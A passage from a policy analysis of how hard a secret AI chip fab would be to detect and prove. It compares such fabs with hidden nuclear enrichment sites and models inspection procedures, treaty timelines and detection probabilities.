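The plant also needs little power. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which express how much separation a plant achieves. Hecker's hosts gave a capacity of 8,000 kg SWU a year, enough for up to 40 kg of bomb-grade uranium. Modern commercial centrifuges use roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per unit. At that rate, the average load would be

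8,000 × 50 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 46 kilowatts

North Korean centrifuges are probably less efficient, and the building needs cooling and lighting. But even at ten times this figure, the plant would draw less than half a megawatt. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) estimates 90,900 kg SWU a year for the whole country. With modern centrifuges, all of North Korea's enrichment would use about half a megawatt, or 4% of the load of plant B, the small 7 nm-class fab.

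Kangson's snow-free roof is consistent with this, because melting snow takes little heat. Ten centimetres of fresh snow contain about 10 kg of water per square metre. Melting that much takes 3.3 megajoules, so a roof that leaks 39 watts per square metre could do it in a day if the air is not too cold. Over the 5,500 m² of Kangson's hall, that is about 0.2 megawatts. A snow-free roof is therefore good evidence that someone is using a building, but any heated workshop could have one.

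Air sampling is little help in finding centrifuge plants. The gas inside the centrifuges is below atmospheric pressure, so a small leak mostly lets air in rather than uranium out. Any uranium hexafluoride that does escape reacts with moisture to form fine particles, which soon become too sparse to find. Glaser and Niemeyer describe a study for the IAEA that compared ways of sampling the environment across a whole country and found that centrifuge plants would be the hardest nuclear activity to detect.

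Reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, was among the easiest activities to detect. When a plant dissolves the fuel, it releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas with a half-life of almost 11 years. Krypton hardly reacts with anything, so it is difficult to remove from the exhaust and can travel a long way. Commercial reprocessing plants release it too, which adds to the background level. Glaser and Niemeyer suggest that the plants' operators could report emissions every day or hour so that analysts could allow for them, but operators have been reluctant.

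A fab falls between these two cases. Its fluorinated gases last as long as krypton-85 or longer and travel just as far, but good abatement can keep plant B's emissions too low for a foreign station to detect.

### A centrifuge plant beside a fab

The centrifuge figures below come from Yongbyon, Kangson and Fordow. None of the accounts gives a staff count, so the staff figure in the table is a guess. Hecker saw two operators in the room where the Yongbyon plant collects its product.

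| | Centrifuge plant | Plant B: small mid-node fab | Plant A: commercial leading-edge fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main production area | 1,200–5,500 m² | 6,000 m² | 40,000 m² |
| Total floor area | Not much more | 36,000 m² | 240,000 m² |
| Electricity | Probably under 0.5 MW for 2,000 centrifuges | 13 MW | 110 MW |
| Permanent staff | 100–300 | 400 | 1,800 |
| Equipment | 2,000–3,000 centrifuges, nearly all alike | 300 tools of about 105 kinds | 2,000 tools, including EUV |
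| Hardest items to obtain | Special steel, magnets, bearings, frequency converters | Immersion DUV scanners | EUV machines |
| Emissions | Traces of uranium | 0.1–2 tonnes of CF4 a year | 0.75–15 tonnes of CF4 a year |
| Time to build | 19 months in an existing building; 4–6 years planned for Fordow | About 22 months | About 22 months |

A fab is much easier to detect by its size and power use than a hidden nuclear plant. Plant B has at least 25 times the electrical load of the Yongbyon hall and about 25 times its floor area. It also needs ultrapure water, bulk gases and regular chemical deliveries in much larger amounts than a centrifuge plant does. Plant A would far exceed every hidden nuclear plant described here in size and power use.

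Fab equipment is also harder to make domestically than centrifuges, which makes a secret fab easier to detect, at least for now. A state that has learned to make one good centrifuge can make thousands of copies in its own workshops. North Korean officials told Hecker that they had produced every component domestically. He could not confirm this, and he listed special steel, ring magnets and vacuum equipment among the items that might limit the country's ability to build more plants. A fab needs a hundred different kinds of machine, and no Chinese company can yet supply the scanners in quantity.

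An order for fab tools attracts much less suspicion than an order for centrifuge parts. Few factories need the particular steel and magnets that go into a centrifuge, so a single odd purchase can start an investigation. A lithography scanner is harder to get than a ring magnet, but an order for one is easier to explain because nearly all orders for chip tools come from fabs that nobody is hiding.

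The size of a secret enrichment plant can also reveal its purpose. American officials argued that Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges were enough for about one bomb a year but too few to fuel a power station, for which 54,000 were planned at Natanz. A small fab, by contrast, has many plausible purposes, such as research, military electronics or a new company's first production line.

Nuclear analysts also face look-alikes. *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* (Pabian, 2015) lists a Syrian cotton mill that analysts suspected of being a centrifuge plant and a round hotel in Iran whose foundations looked like a reactor's. The United States also suspected a secret nuclear site at Kumchang-ri in North Korea, but its inspectors found empty tunnels. A visitor can quickly rule out a cotton mill because it has no reason to contain enriched uranium. A display factory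 is harder to rule out as a secret fab because it contains many of the same gases, chemicals and machines.

The difference between nuclear sites and fabs is especially large once inspectors are inside, because nuclear material leaves radioactive traces. At Natanz, the IAEA wiped surfaces and measured the uranium particles it picked up. The samples contained up to 4.4% uranium-235, consistent with Iran's declared limit of 5%. Dust from a fab would not reveal its process node the way these particles revealed enrichment levels, so inspectors would need to see the scanners or obtain a chip.

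A secret site is also harder to notice when the legal industry is large. In 2009 Iran had declared one main enrichment site, so a second was immediately suspicious. China has so many legal fabs that one more would not stand out unless China had to declare them all.

Both kinds of plant depend on other facilities that could reveal them. Gerami and Acton (2009) pointed out in *What Else Is Iran Hiding?* that a secret centrifuge plant needs a supply of feedstock. Iran would have had to divert this feedstock, uranium hexafluoride, from a plant under inspection or have a secret source of it too. Chips from a secret AI chip fab need high-bandwidth memory, packaging and eventually a data centre. The builder can hide some of these needs inside a large civilian industry, which is harder to do with uranium.

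### If Fordow came to light, would a fab?

The official accounts of how Fordow was found describe early information about the plant's intended use, followed by years of watching the construction. They do not mention its size or power use, so Iran's failure to hide a small plant inside a mountain does not show that no state could hide a fab, which is larger and uses far more power. A fab's extra electricity use would help reveal it only if somebody could see the records and had a reason to examine them. A well-placed source could expose a plant of any size, but there is no guarantee of having one.

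The argument also depends on intelligence services searching for a fab as hard as they searched for Fordow. They had known about Natanz since at least 2002 and expected Iran to build a second, secret plant. They had decades of experience with nuclear programmes, and the IAEA had run its own satellite-image unit since 2001. Fabs have no inspectorate like the IAEA. An agreement on AI chips could create one and would give governments a strong motive to search, but analysts would need time to learn which clues are useful.

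Fordow is also a poor guide to the average hidden plant, because people can only cite the plants that came to light. Suppose that states build ten secret plants and each has a 30% chance of discovery. The chance that at least one becomes a famous success is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

If each plant had a 90% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be almost exactly 100%. Finding one plant is therefore nearly as likely if most secret plants stay hidden as if almost none do. Kangson and the first Yongbyon hall show that it is realistic to think most stay hidden. The IAEA told Iran that Fordow reduced the agency's confidence that there were no other secret plants.

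The host country also affects how hard a plant is to find. China, the state most likely to be able to build plant B, has about 6 times the area of Iran, 50 times that of Syria and 80 times that of North Korea. It also has far more industry to hide a plant in, and its own toolmakers can supply part of the equipment. Iran and North Korea relied on foreign technology for their centrifuges, and Syria had North Korean help with its reactor, which gave foreign intelligence services more people and shipments to watch. A Chinese fab that still needed Dutch scanners would have some of the same weakness, though much less if it were built from stockpiled or domestic machines.

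Finally, a secret fab might already be running by the time anyone proved what it was. Fordow became public 27 to 44 months after construction of the enrichment plant began, and Iran did not plan to start operating it until 2011. With the same delay, a plant B built at the average Chinese pace would already have run for 5 to 22 months. At full output and a 50% yield, it could have made the equivalent of 130,000 to 580,000 H100s in that time. The United States knew about Fordow before the announcement and could have acted sooner. It waited until construction was far enough along to rule out innocent explanations, and a fab inside a display factory might never reach that stage.

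## Confirming a suspected site

An analyst who suspects that a plant is a secret fab still has to persuade governments that have no reason to trust the analyst's own government. In the hypothetical case of the plant registered as a display factory, a correct accusation failed because the images had an innocent explanation and the accusing government couldn't name its informant, an engineer at the plant. It would be better to test the innocent explanations first and look for evidence that other governments can check for themselves.

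### Testing the rival explanations

An analyst who has only satellite images of a large windowless plant first lists what it could be. It could be an ordinary display factory, or a legal 90 nm fab that makes display driver chips and has a careless entry in the company register. It could also be a secret 7 nm-class fab that makes no displays, or a real display factory with a secret fab in one wing.

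Before collecting more evidence, the analyst then predicts what they would find if each explanation were true, because people can easily make evidence fit a favourite explanation afterwards. Intelligence agencies teach a version of this procedure as "analysis of competing hypotheses".

| Observation | Display factory | 90 nm fab | Secret 7 nm fab | Display factory with a secret fab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
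| Steady power use, gas yard, scrubbers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CF4 and NF3 downwind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sheets of glass arriving | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Adverts for people who polish 300 mm wafers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Service visits to immersion DUV scanners | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Power records and air samples can't distinguish between these explanations, however accurate they are. Glass deliveries are more useful evidence. A display factory that processes 30,000 sheets a month, each 1.5 by 1.85 metres and half a millimetre thick, takes in about 100 tonnes of glass a month. Plant B, the small 7 nm-class fab, takes in about 4 tonnes of wafers a year. Someone watching the road could notice the difference. Only a few companies make display glass, so their sales records might also show whether the site buys it.

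Suppose the images leave a 1 in 100 chance that the plant makes chips and no displays. Each new observation changes the odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the observation at a chip plant ÷ its chance at a display factory)

A rise in CF4 is about equally likely at a chip plant and a display factory, so the odds that the site is a chip plant stay at 1 to 99. Two months without a glass delivery might have a 90% chance at a chip plant and a 5% chance at a display factory that is short of orders, a ratio of 18. An advert for wafer polishers might have a 30% chance at a chip plant and a 1% chance at a display factory, a ratio of 30. If these two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds become 540 to 99, or a probability of about 85% that the site is a chip plant.

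But the legal 90 nm fab would produce both observations too. To rule it out, the analyst has to learn about the scanners from a service engineer, a toolmaker's records or a visit. The glass test also fails if the secret fab is in one wing of a working display factory, because glass would still arrive.

### Asking for an explanation

The next step is to ask the government concerned. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lets any member raise a concern about another. The other member must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled this procedure, allows ten days for clarification.

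It is best for the accuser to ask specific questions, such as who supplies the glass, who buys the panels and how many exposure machines the plant has. A false answer may be more useful than silence. If the named glass supplier has never dealt with the plant, the accuser can show that to its allies without explaining what first made it suspicious.

The accused government might offer a video tour. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes live video inspections of data centres, in which company staff show an auditor the building, server rooms and serial numbers. It describes them as cheaper but less robust than in-person visits, and suggests using them to follow up an earlier visit. At a suspected fab, a tour that showed nothing suspicious would prove little, because the staff could leave out a wing.

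Asking for clarification also warns the builder. The draft treaty lets a member request an inspection without doing so first, which is probably wiser when the most important evidence is easy to move.

### What inspectors could check within hours

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of fabs and data centres as possible with current methods, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. A few checks at the invented plant would largely establish whether it is a fab.

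Inspectors would look first at the lithography tools. An engineer could tell a chip scanner from a display factory's exposure machine on sight, because the scanner holds a 300 mm wafer and the display machine holds a sheet of glass more than a metre wide. Inspectors could then use the scanner's serial number to find it in its maker's sales records. Wasil and colleagues point out that finding an EUV machine would make it relatively easy to know what kind of chips a plant can make, and that the number of lithography machines limits how many chips it can make. Three DUV scanners working at full capacity could expose at most 60,000 to 80,000 wafers a year for 7 nm-class chips.

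Sealed wafer carriers are good evidence that a site makes chips rather than displays, because a display factory has no use for them. Photomask size also helps tell the two apart, since masks for chips are about 15 cm square, while those for displays can be more than a metre across.

Gas cabinets can be ambiguous, because chip fabs and display factories both use silane, phosphine and NF3. Tungsten hexafluoride, which chipmakers use to fill the tiny contacts above transistors, would be harder to explain at a display factory. Vibration-isolated floors and exhaust samples are quick to check but would do little to distinguish the two, since display factories also have stiff floors and similar exhaust.

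Inspectors need a wafer to establish the process node. With an electron microscope, they could measure the distance between neighbouring transistor gates, which is roughly 55 to 60 nm in a 7 nm-class process and about twice that at 28 nm. They would not have to prove what the chips are for, because the draft treaty halts AI chip production at any unmonitored facility, whatever its owner intended.

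### How quickly the evidence could disappear

Staff would remove wafers and computer files first. If each wafer spends 90 days in production, plant B holds about 7,900 at any time, in about 316 boxes. The boxes would fit in one lorry, which staff could load in a night.

The tools are much harder to remove. A builder willing to wreck a scanner might drag it out in a day or two, but would leave cut pipes, a special base in the floor and a gap in the production line. Clearing out all 300 tools would probably take weeks. So with a day's notice, the builder could hide what the plant had been making but could not easily hide that it was a fab.

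The rules on notice and searches therefore matter a great deal. The main existing model is the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, describes its procedure.

| | MIRI's draft treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Executive Council, by consensus | The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours |
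| Access to the site | Within 24 hours of the Council's call | Up to 108 hours after the team enters the country, plus at least 12 hours' notice |
| Inspectors | Both the accuser and the accused must approve them | The organisation's head chooses them; none may come from either country |
| Searches at the exits | People and vehicles | Vehicles, but not people or private cars |
| Limit | 20 inspections a year in each country | 84 hours for each inspection, unless the host agrees to more |

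Under the chemical weapons timetable, a fab's builder would have up to five days from the first notice. The exemption for private cars would also be a serious weakness, because 200 of plant B's employees could remove every wafer in one evening by driving home with two boxes each. MIRI's draft is better on both the timing and the treatment of private cars.

The Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own plant. Each could also reject the proposed inspectors. A veto would look suspicious but would still keep the inspectors out. Under the chemical weapons rules, an accused country would need most of the Council on its side to block an inspection.

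A right to inspect is also of little use if nobody exercises it. By 2021, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had ever requested a challenge inspection. The New START nuclear treaty allowed 18 routine inspections a year, according to Wasil and colleagues, so a visit did not imply an accusation. Members of an AI agreement could similarly use some of their 20 inspections on ordinary factories. Baker also outlines searches for undeclared chipmaking machines at declared fabs.

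### Protecting secrets during a visit

An honest display company has reasons to keep inspectors out, since its process settings are valuable to competitors. A government might also say, perhaps truthfully, that the closed wing makes military electronics. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff: a state may believe that the openness needed to prove its compliance would make it less secure.

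The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host protect sensitive information during an inspection through "managed access". The host can cover equipment, log off computers, remove papers, and admit only one inspector to some areas. It must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is innocent, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look in from the entrance. The inspectors' report assesses how much access and cooperation they received.

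Some of these measures would suit a fab well. The host can limit chemical analysis to testing whether a banned substance is present. Inspectors could similarly check a wafer's node without seeing its circuit, using a microscope that shows only whether the gates are closer together than an agreed distance.

Random selection would work less well. The host can ask inspectors to choose a certain number of rooms to visit instead of seeing them all. Suppose the plant has 40 rooms and they may choose ten. If the scanners are spread over three rooms, the chance of finding at least one is

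1 − (30 × 29 × 28) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 59%

If all the scanners are in one room, as they probably would be, inspectors who search a quarter of the rooms at random have only a 25% chance of finding them. A brief look into every room would reveal more about a fab than a thorough search of a quarter of them, and would probably expose fewer secrets.

### Empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

The American inspection of Kumchang-ri, in North Korea, shows the risk of acting on evidence that fits several explanations. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, satellite photographs showed tunnels and pipelines being built there in 1989. Suspicion grew when it emerged that the military crew that had built the Yongbyon nuclear complex was working at the site. The heaps of soil suggested an underground space large enough for a reactor or a plutonium extraction plant, and the dams and pipeline looked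 like parts of a cooling system. *Kumchangni*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), says a South Korean legislator claimed in 1998 that the site would soon produce enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

Most of these clues would fit any large underground project. Quinones, a former State Department official, pointed out in *North Korea's Underground Construction* that North Korea puts many kinds of facilities underground. He blamed the reports on leaks by intelligence officials who wanted to influence policy, and urged the government to inspect the site before drawing conclusions.

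North Korea said the tunnels were for storing food and demanded $300 million to allow a visit. After months of negotiation it dropped the demand, and the United States agreed to help it grow potatoes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*. American food aid also continued, though Washington insisted it was purely humanitarian.

In May 1999 a team of 14 Americans measured and filmed the tunnels. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reproduces the official report, which says that almost all the tunnels were still bare rock and that there was no sign anyone had ever installed equipment. The United States concluded that the site was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for extracting plutonium, but that North Korea could adapt it with substantial changes.

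Sceptics said that satellites had shown more vehicles and people at the site before the visit, so North Korea might have moved equipment out. The US State Department replied that construction had not reached the stage at which it would expect to see such equipment. That answers the sceptics well, but it also means that the inspection came too early to reveal what North Korea had planned. A second visit in May 2000 found the tunnels unchanged, according to the *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

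The suspicion, together with a North Korean missile launch over Japan, also led Congress to threaten the funding for the 1994 agreement that had frozen North Korea's known plutonium programme. The visits came much too late to catch a builder who had something to hide. The team arrived at the site nine weeks after the deal on access, which might be long enough to strip plant B of its wafers and many of its tools.

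### When to accuse, and what to reveal

A government that accuses too early may be wrong, and one that waits may let a real fab run. If F is the cost of a false accusation, W is the cost of waiting when the fab is real, and p is the chance that it is real, then accusing is the better choice when

p > F ÷ (F + W)

A 20% chance that the site is a secret fab is enough to justify an accusation if waiting would do four times as much harm as a false accusation. The government should be 90% sure if a false accusation would do nine times as much harm as waiting.

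The harm from waiting depends mainly on whether the plant is running. At full output and a 50% yield, plant B could make the equivalent of another 79,000 H100s during three more months of watching. Before production starts, waiting does much less harm and the evidence usually improves. The best time to inspect a suspected fab is therefore after its first scanners arrive and before it makes chips in large numbers. Inspectors visited Kumchang-ri before the equivalent of the scanners had arrived.

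The harm from a mistaken accusation depends on what the accuser does next. A mistaken request for a visit might cause some embarrassment and use up one of the year's 20 inspections. But MIRI's draft also permits sabotage and military attacks as a last resort, on "credible evidence" of a serious violation. A government should be far more certain before it attacks a suspected site than before it requests an inspection.

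The accuser must also decide how much of its evidence to reveal. A request under the Chemical Weapons Convention must include "all appropriate information" behind the concern. The problem is larger under MIRI's draft, because its technical body must pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If a member reported what a Chinese engineer had said, the Chinese government would receive the report. The body must also protect whistleblowers' identities, but the draft does not explain how it could do both.

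The accuser can reduce the risk by using the secret source to find evidence that it can show. If the engineer says that no glass ever arrives, someone else can watch the road for deliveries. The accuser can also leave out details that few people know. Of the 650 or so people who would know that plant B is a fab, perhaps only 30 would know its wafer starts, so quoting that number could identify her. Asking to inspect five display factories at once would make it less obvious that someone had informed on one of them, but would require four extra inspections.

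The engineer is safest if she leaves before the accusation. The draft obliges members to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe travel documents. But her departure might alert the builder, and arranging it could take months while the plant continues to make chips.

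## Estimating the chance of detection

A government deciding whether to join an agreement on AI chips would want to know how likely a secret fab is to be detected. There seems to be no published figure, but the evidence on each channel supports a rough estimate. The rates below are illustrative. They are based on a few cases and a lot of judgement, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones.

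The first step is to estimate the chance of suspicion, meaning that some outside intelligence service comes to think a particular site or project is probably a secret fab. Proof comes later and needs a separate calculation. Time is measured from the start of construction or, for an existing building, the start of its conversion.

### A yearly rate for each channel

Suppose a channel of evidence has a detection rate of r per year. The chance that it misses the fab for t years is e^(−rt). A rate of 0.1 means a 9.5% chance of detection in one year, and a rate of 1 means 63%. If the channels fail independently, the chance that they all miss is the product of their separate chances, so the rates simply add up:

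P = 1 − e^(−(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)t)

Each cell in the table gives a low, a middle and a high rate for plant A (the commercial-scale leading-edge fab), plant B (the small 7 nm-class fab) and plant C (plant B inside an existing industrial complex).

| Channel | Plant A | Plant B | Plant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, including heat | 0.1 / 0.5 / 1.4 | 0.02 / 0.1 / 0.3 | 0 / 0.01 / 0.05 |
| Power and water records | 0.02 / 0.1 / 0.2 | 0 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0 / 0 / 0.01 |
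| Air samples | 0 / 0.02 / 0.1 | 0 / 0 / 0.01 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Purchases, filings and service visits | 0.1 / 0.4 / 1.0 | 0.03 / 0.15 / 0.4 | 0.01 / 0.08 / 0.2 |
| Human sources and interception | 0.03 / 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.01 / 0.07 / 0.16 | 0.01 / 0.07 / 0.16 |
| Total | 0.25 / 1.32 / 3.4 | 0.06 / 0.33 / 0.92 | 0.02 / 0.16 / 0.42 |

The high rates for images are based on a government searching the whole country every year with a classifier that flags 95% of fabs, and an analyst looking at each flagged site. If the analyst recognises plant A four times in five, the yearly chance is 76%, which is a rate of 1.4. Plant B has no transmission line and perhaps no gas columns, so its high rate is based on the analyst recognising it only a quarter of the time. The middle and low rates are much lower because nobody has publicly found an unexplained fab this way. Plant C's rate is close to zero because an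 analyst who looks closely would see a genuine factory.

Utility records are hard for a foreign service to get, and only plant A's load is large enough to show up in regional figures. Air samples add almost nothing to the chance of detection unless the builder neglects abatement. Even the CFC-11 emissions from eastern China, hundreds of times larger than plant A's CF4 emissions, went undiscovered for about five years.

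Smuggled AI chips offer a rough guide to how much purchasing evidence misses. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found that indictments and investigative reporting pointed to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted to China by the end of 2025. It estimated the true total at 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. On the median estimate, about 45% of the smuggled computing power had left public evidence in the roughly three years since US controls began, a detection rate of 0.2 a year. At the top of the range, the share is 19% and the rate is 0.07. The true total may have grown since. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, enough to power about a million H100s.

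Plant B's middle rate of 0.15 lies between the two figures from Epoch AI's range. Scanners are much easier to trace than chips because there are few of them and they need regular service, but a shipment of either may lead only to a shell company. The high rate of 0.4 is a little lower than experience with Huawei-linked fabs would suggest, because those companies were openly registered. The low rate assumes the builder uses stockpiled or domestic tools. Plant A's rates are higher because its EUV machines can come only from ASML, and plant C's are lower because its host may have its own reasons to buy tools.

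The low and high rates for human sources come from the two values in Grimes's leak model, with the smaller applied to everyone involved and the larger to those who know the plant is a fab. The middle rate is based on China's secret EUV project, which became public about six years after recruitment began, or 0.17 a year for a network with thousands of engineers. Scaling that rate by the number of people who know, then doubling it because a foreign service needs only one private source, gives about 0.3 for plant A and 0.07 for plant B. The doubling is a guess. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) mentions a prominent China watcher who thought the project might be a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities, so intelligence services may not always know long before reporters do.

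The nuclear cases provide a check on the totals. The six sites in Iran, Syria and North Korea went unsuspected for a combined total of about 21 years, using the middle of each range, and intelligence services came to suspect five of them. That is about 0.24 detections per site per year, which falls between the middle totals for plants B and C. The true nuclear rate is probably lower, because the calculation omits sites that nobody has found. Including one undiscovered plant that had run for 20 years would roughly halve the estimate.

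### Three plants over three and six years

Chinese fabs start production an average of about 22 months after construction begins. At that pace, the first three years after construction begins include a little over a year of production, and the first six include more than four. The last column of the table allows for a shared failure, explained below.

| Plant and rates | Suspected within 3 years | Suspected within 6 years | Within 6 years, allowing for a shared failure |
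|---|---|---|---|
| A, low | 53% | 78% | 59% |
| A, middle | 98% | over 99% | 86% |
| A, high | over 99% | over 99% | 96% |
| B, low | 16% | 30% | 22% |
| B, middle | 63% | 86% | 66% |
| B, high | 94% | over 99% | 82% |
| C, low | 6% | 11% | 8% |
| C, middle | 38% | 62% | 46% |
| C, high | 72% | 92% | 71% |

Plant A would be very hard to keep secret unless outsiders barely looked. The range for plant B is so wide that a confident claim either way would be hard to defend. A builder with access to a site like plant C's has a reasonable chance of staying hidden for three years, even against a moderately good search.

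### When one mistake disables several channels

The figures that assume independence overstate the chance of detection, because a single cause can make several channels fail together. If a good cover story leads an agency to classify a plant as a display factory, the images, the power bills and the gas in the air will all seem to confirm it, and nobody will ask the toolmakers about the address. An agency official secretly working for the builder's government could also reveal which suppliers the agency watches and which engineers it has approached, and the builder could then avoid all of them.

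The agency may not know that this has happened. The official history of the American atomic bomb project, according to the Federation of American Scientists, concluded that prompt action had kept spies from passing on "any substantial amount" of information, but Soviet agents had penetrated the project.

A simple way to include this is to suppose that there is a chance q of a shared failure that cuts every rate to a tenth. If R is the total rate, then

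P = (1 − q)(1 − e^(−Rt)) + q(1 − e^(−Rt/10))

The last column of the table uses q = 30%. Two of the seven secret nuclear projects described earlier arguably fit the pattern. Inspectors in Iraq concentrated on declared sites and had little reason to look for an abandoned enrichment method, and American analysts noticed Kangson three years before they suspected it had a nuclear role. Two cases are weak evidence for 30%, but a q of zero would be harder to justify.

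With plant B's middle rates, the chance of detection within six years falls from 86% to 66%. Adding channels can't make up the difference, because in the 30% of cases with a shared failure, the agency detects at only a tenth of its usual rate, however high that rate is. For plant C, whose rates already allow for a cover story, the 30% should be read as covering other causes of shared failure, such as a mole.

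Uncertainty about the rates has a similar effect. If the low, middle and high rates for plant B are equally likely, the chance of detection within six years is the average of the three results, or 72%. Averaging the rates before applying the formula would give 93%, which is too high, because high rates can't make up for the cases in which the search is poor.

A plant that goes undetected in its first years therefore also becomes harder to find, and a second search with the same methods tends to miss whatever the first one missed. On the same assumptions, the chance of suspicion in plant B's first year is 31%. If six years pass without suspicion, the low rates are about 83% likely to be right, and the chance of detection in the seventh year is only about 10%.

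Evidence from one channel can also make evidence from another easier to find or interpret, which the formula leaves out. In Syria, analysts used a tip about a region to decide where to look, and found the building in images they could have examined earlier. Two clues that are each too weak to raise suspicion may be enough together. These effects raise the true chance of detection, but only if the agency's shipping and imagery analysts talk to each other.

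### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from plant B's middle estimate of 63% within three years and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Least favourable to the searcher | Most favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Type of plant (C or A, middle rates) | 38% | 98% |
| Purchases, filings and service visits | 47% | 82% |
| Chance of a shared failure (50% or none) | 36% | 63% |
| Satellite images | 53% | 80% |
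| Human sources and interception | 56% | 72% |
| Power and water records | 62% | 67% |
| Air samples | 63% | 64% |

The builder's choice of site makes the largest difference, and an agreement can influence that choice by requiring states to declare every fab.

Purchases come next, but that channel is likely to weaken as China makes more of its own tools. Lithography tools will probably be the last it replaces. ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. A Chinese equivalent would involve many firms and potential informants, though most of the records would be inside China. If the purchasing rate for plant B fell to its low value, a searcher could restore the original 63% by raising the rate for images from 0.1 to 0.22, which means recognising about 20%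 of such plants each year instead of 10%.

Utility records and air samples hardly affect the chance that anyone will start to suspect a secret fab. They are more useful for checking a site that someone has already picked out, but the model doesn't include that use.

### Suspicion, proof and the first chips

Evidence that would persuade other governments usually takes much longer to obtain. In the nuclear cases, the wait between suspicion and evidence from inside the site was about a year for Natanz and the second Yongbyon plant, about two years for Al Kibar once analysts had found the building, and about 14 years for Kangson. An average of four years, or a rate of 0.25 a year, is a reasonable guess for plant B. The calculation uses a higher rate of 0.5 for plant A, which should be quicker to prove because it is hard to explain away, and a lower rate of 0.1 for plant C, because its host could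 account for most of the evidence.

If R is the yearly rate of suspicion and s is the yearly rate of proof after suspicion, the chance of proof by time t is

1 − (R·e^(−st) − s·e^(−Rt)) ÷ (R − s)

The table uses the middle rates and leaves out shared failures. It assumes that plants A and B take 22 months to build and that plant C, which already has a shell and utilities, takes 12.

| | Plant A | Plant B | Plant C |
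|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected before production starts | 91% | 45% | 15% |
| Proved before production starts | 41% | 10% | 1% |
| Suspected within 3 years | 98% | 63% | 38% |
| Proved within 3 years | 65% | 21% | 6% |
| Suspected within 6 years | over 99% | 86% | 62% |
| Proved within 6 years | 92% | 51% | 17% |

An 86% chance of "catching" plant B within six years could therefore mean that nearly half of such plants have made chips for four years without anyone proving it.

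The longer detection takes, the more chips the plant can make. At full output and a 50% yield, plant B makes the equivalent of about 315,000 H100s a year. If production stopped as soon as anyone suspected the plant, it would make an average of about 390,000 H100-equivalents in the first six years. If production stopped only on proof, the average would be about 910,000, out of a maximum of 1.3 million. Raising the detection rate during construction would prevent more production than raising it afterwards, because a plant found before it opens makes no chips. These averages are somewhat too high because a new fab takes time to reach full output.

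An agreement could shorten the wait for proof even without better satellites. Quick challenge inspections, or a rule that treats refusing one as a breach, would raise s. If s for plant B rose from 0.25 to 1, the chance of proof within three years would increase from 21% to about 47%.

### How to interpret silence

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain country has a secret fab, and an 80% chance that the analyst's service would have seen it by now. The service has seen nothing. Bayes's rule compares the two ways that could happen. There is a fab and the service missed it (0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02), or there is no fab (0.90):

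0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.90) ≈ 2%

The probability falls from 10% to about 2%, so finding nothing can be good evidence that there is no secret fab. But the result depends heavily on the 80% chance of detection. With plant B's six-year figure of 66%, which allows for a shared failure, the probability falls only to 3.6%. With plant C's 46%, it falls to 5.7%, and with plant C's low rates it barely changes.

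A single figure for "a secret fab" also doesn't show that finding nothing rules out some plants much better than others. Suppose the original 10% consists of 1% for a plant like A, 4% for B and 5% for C. After six years of finding nothing, using the middle figures with a shared failure, the total falls to about 4.5%, and plant C accounts for nearly two-thirds of that. The analyst should then spend much more of the next year's budget on visiting display factories and older fabs than on searching empty valleys.

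The lack of a sighting is evidence against a secret fab only if someone was looking for one. In a country where no agency has ever searched for fabs, the chance of having seen one is close to the low rates or below them. The United States knew about Fordow for several years before it said anything, so a member of the public, or a small country without its own intelligence service, should draw a weaker conclusion from hearing nothing than an American official could. A real search also always produces some leads, because even a good classifier flags hundreds of innocent buildings, as the calculation for satellite images showed. "No sighting" therefore has to mean that the service followed up its leads and explained them, and any it gave up on should raise the estimated chance that a secret fab exists.

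A low probability that a secret fab exists today may not stay low, since a government could start building one tomorrow. With plant B's middle rates, a fab that broke ground a year ago would have had only a 28% chance of attracting suspicion by now.

### What researchers have concluded

Published judgments on secret fabs are mostly short passages in papers about something else, and none of them gives a probability.

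Baker's 2023 study of nuclear arms control is cautiously encouraging. The methods it proposes for finding secret fabs are much like those nuclear inspectors use to find secret sites, and the strongest version of the inspectors' system has no known major failure. One objection is that the value of this record depends on how likely outsiders were to notice a failure. Another is that a fab leaves no trace as conclusive as enriched uranium.

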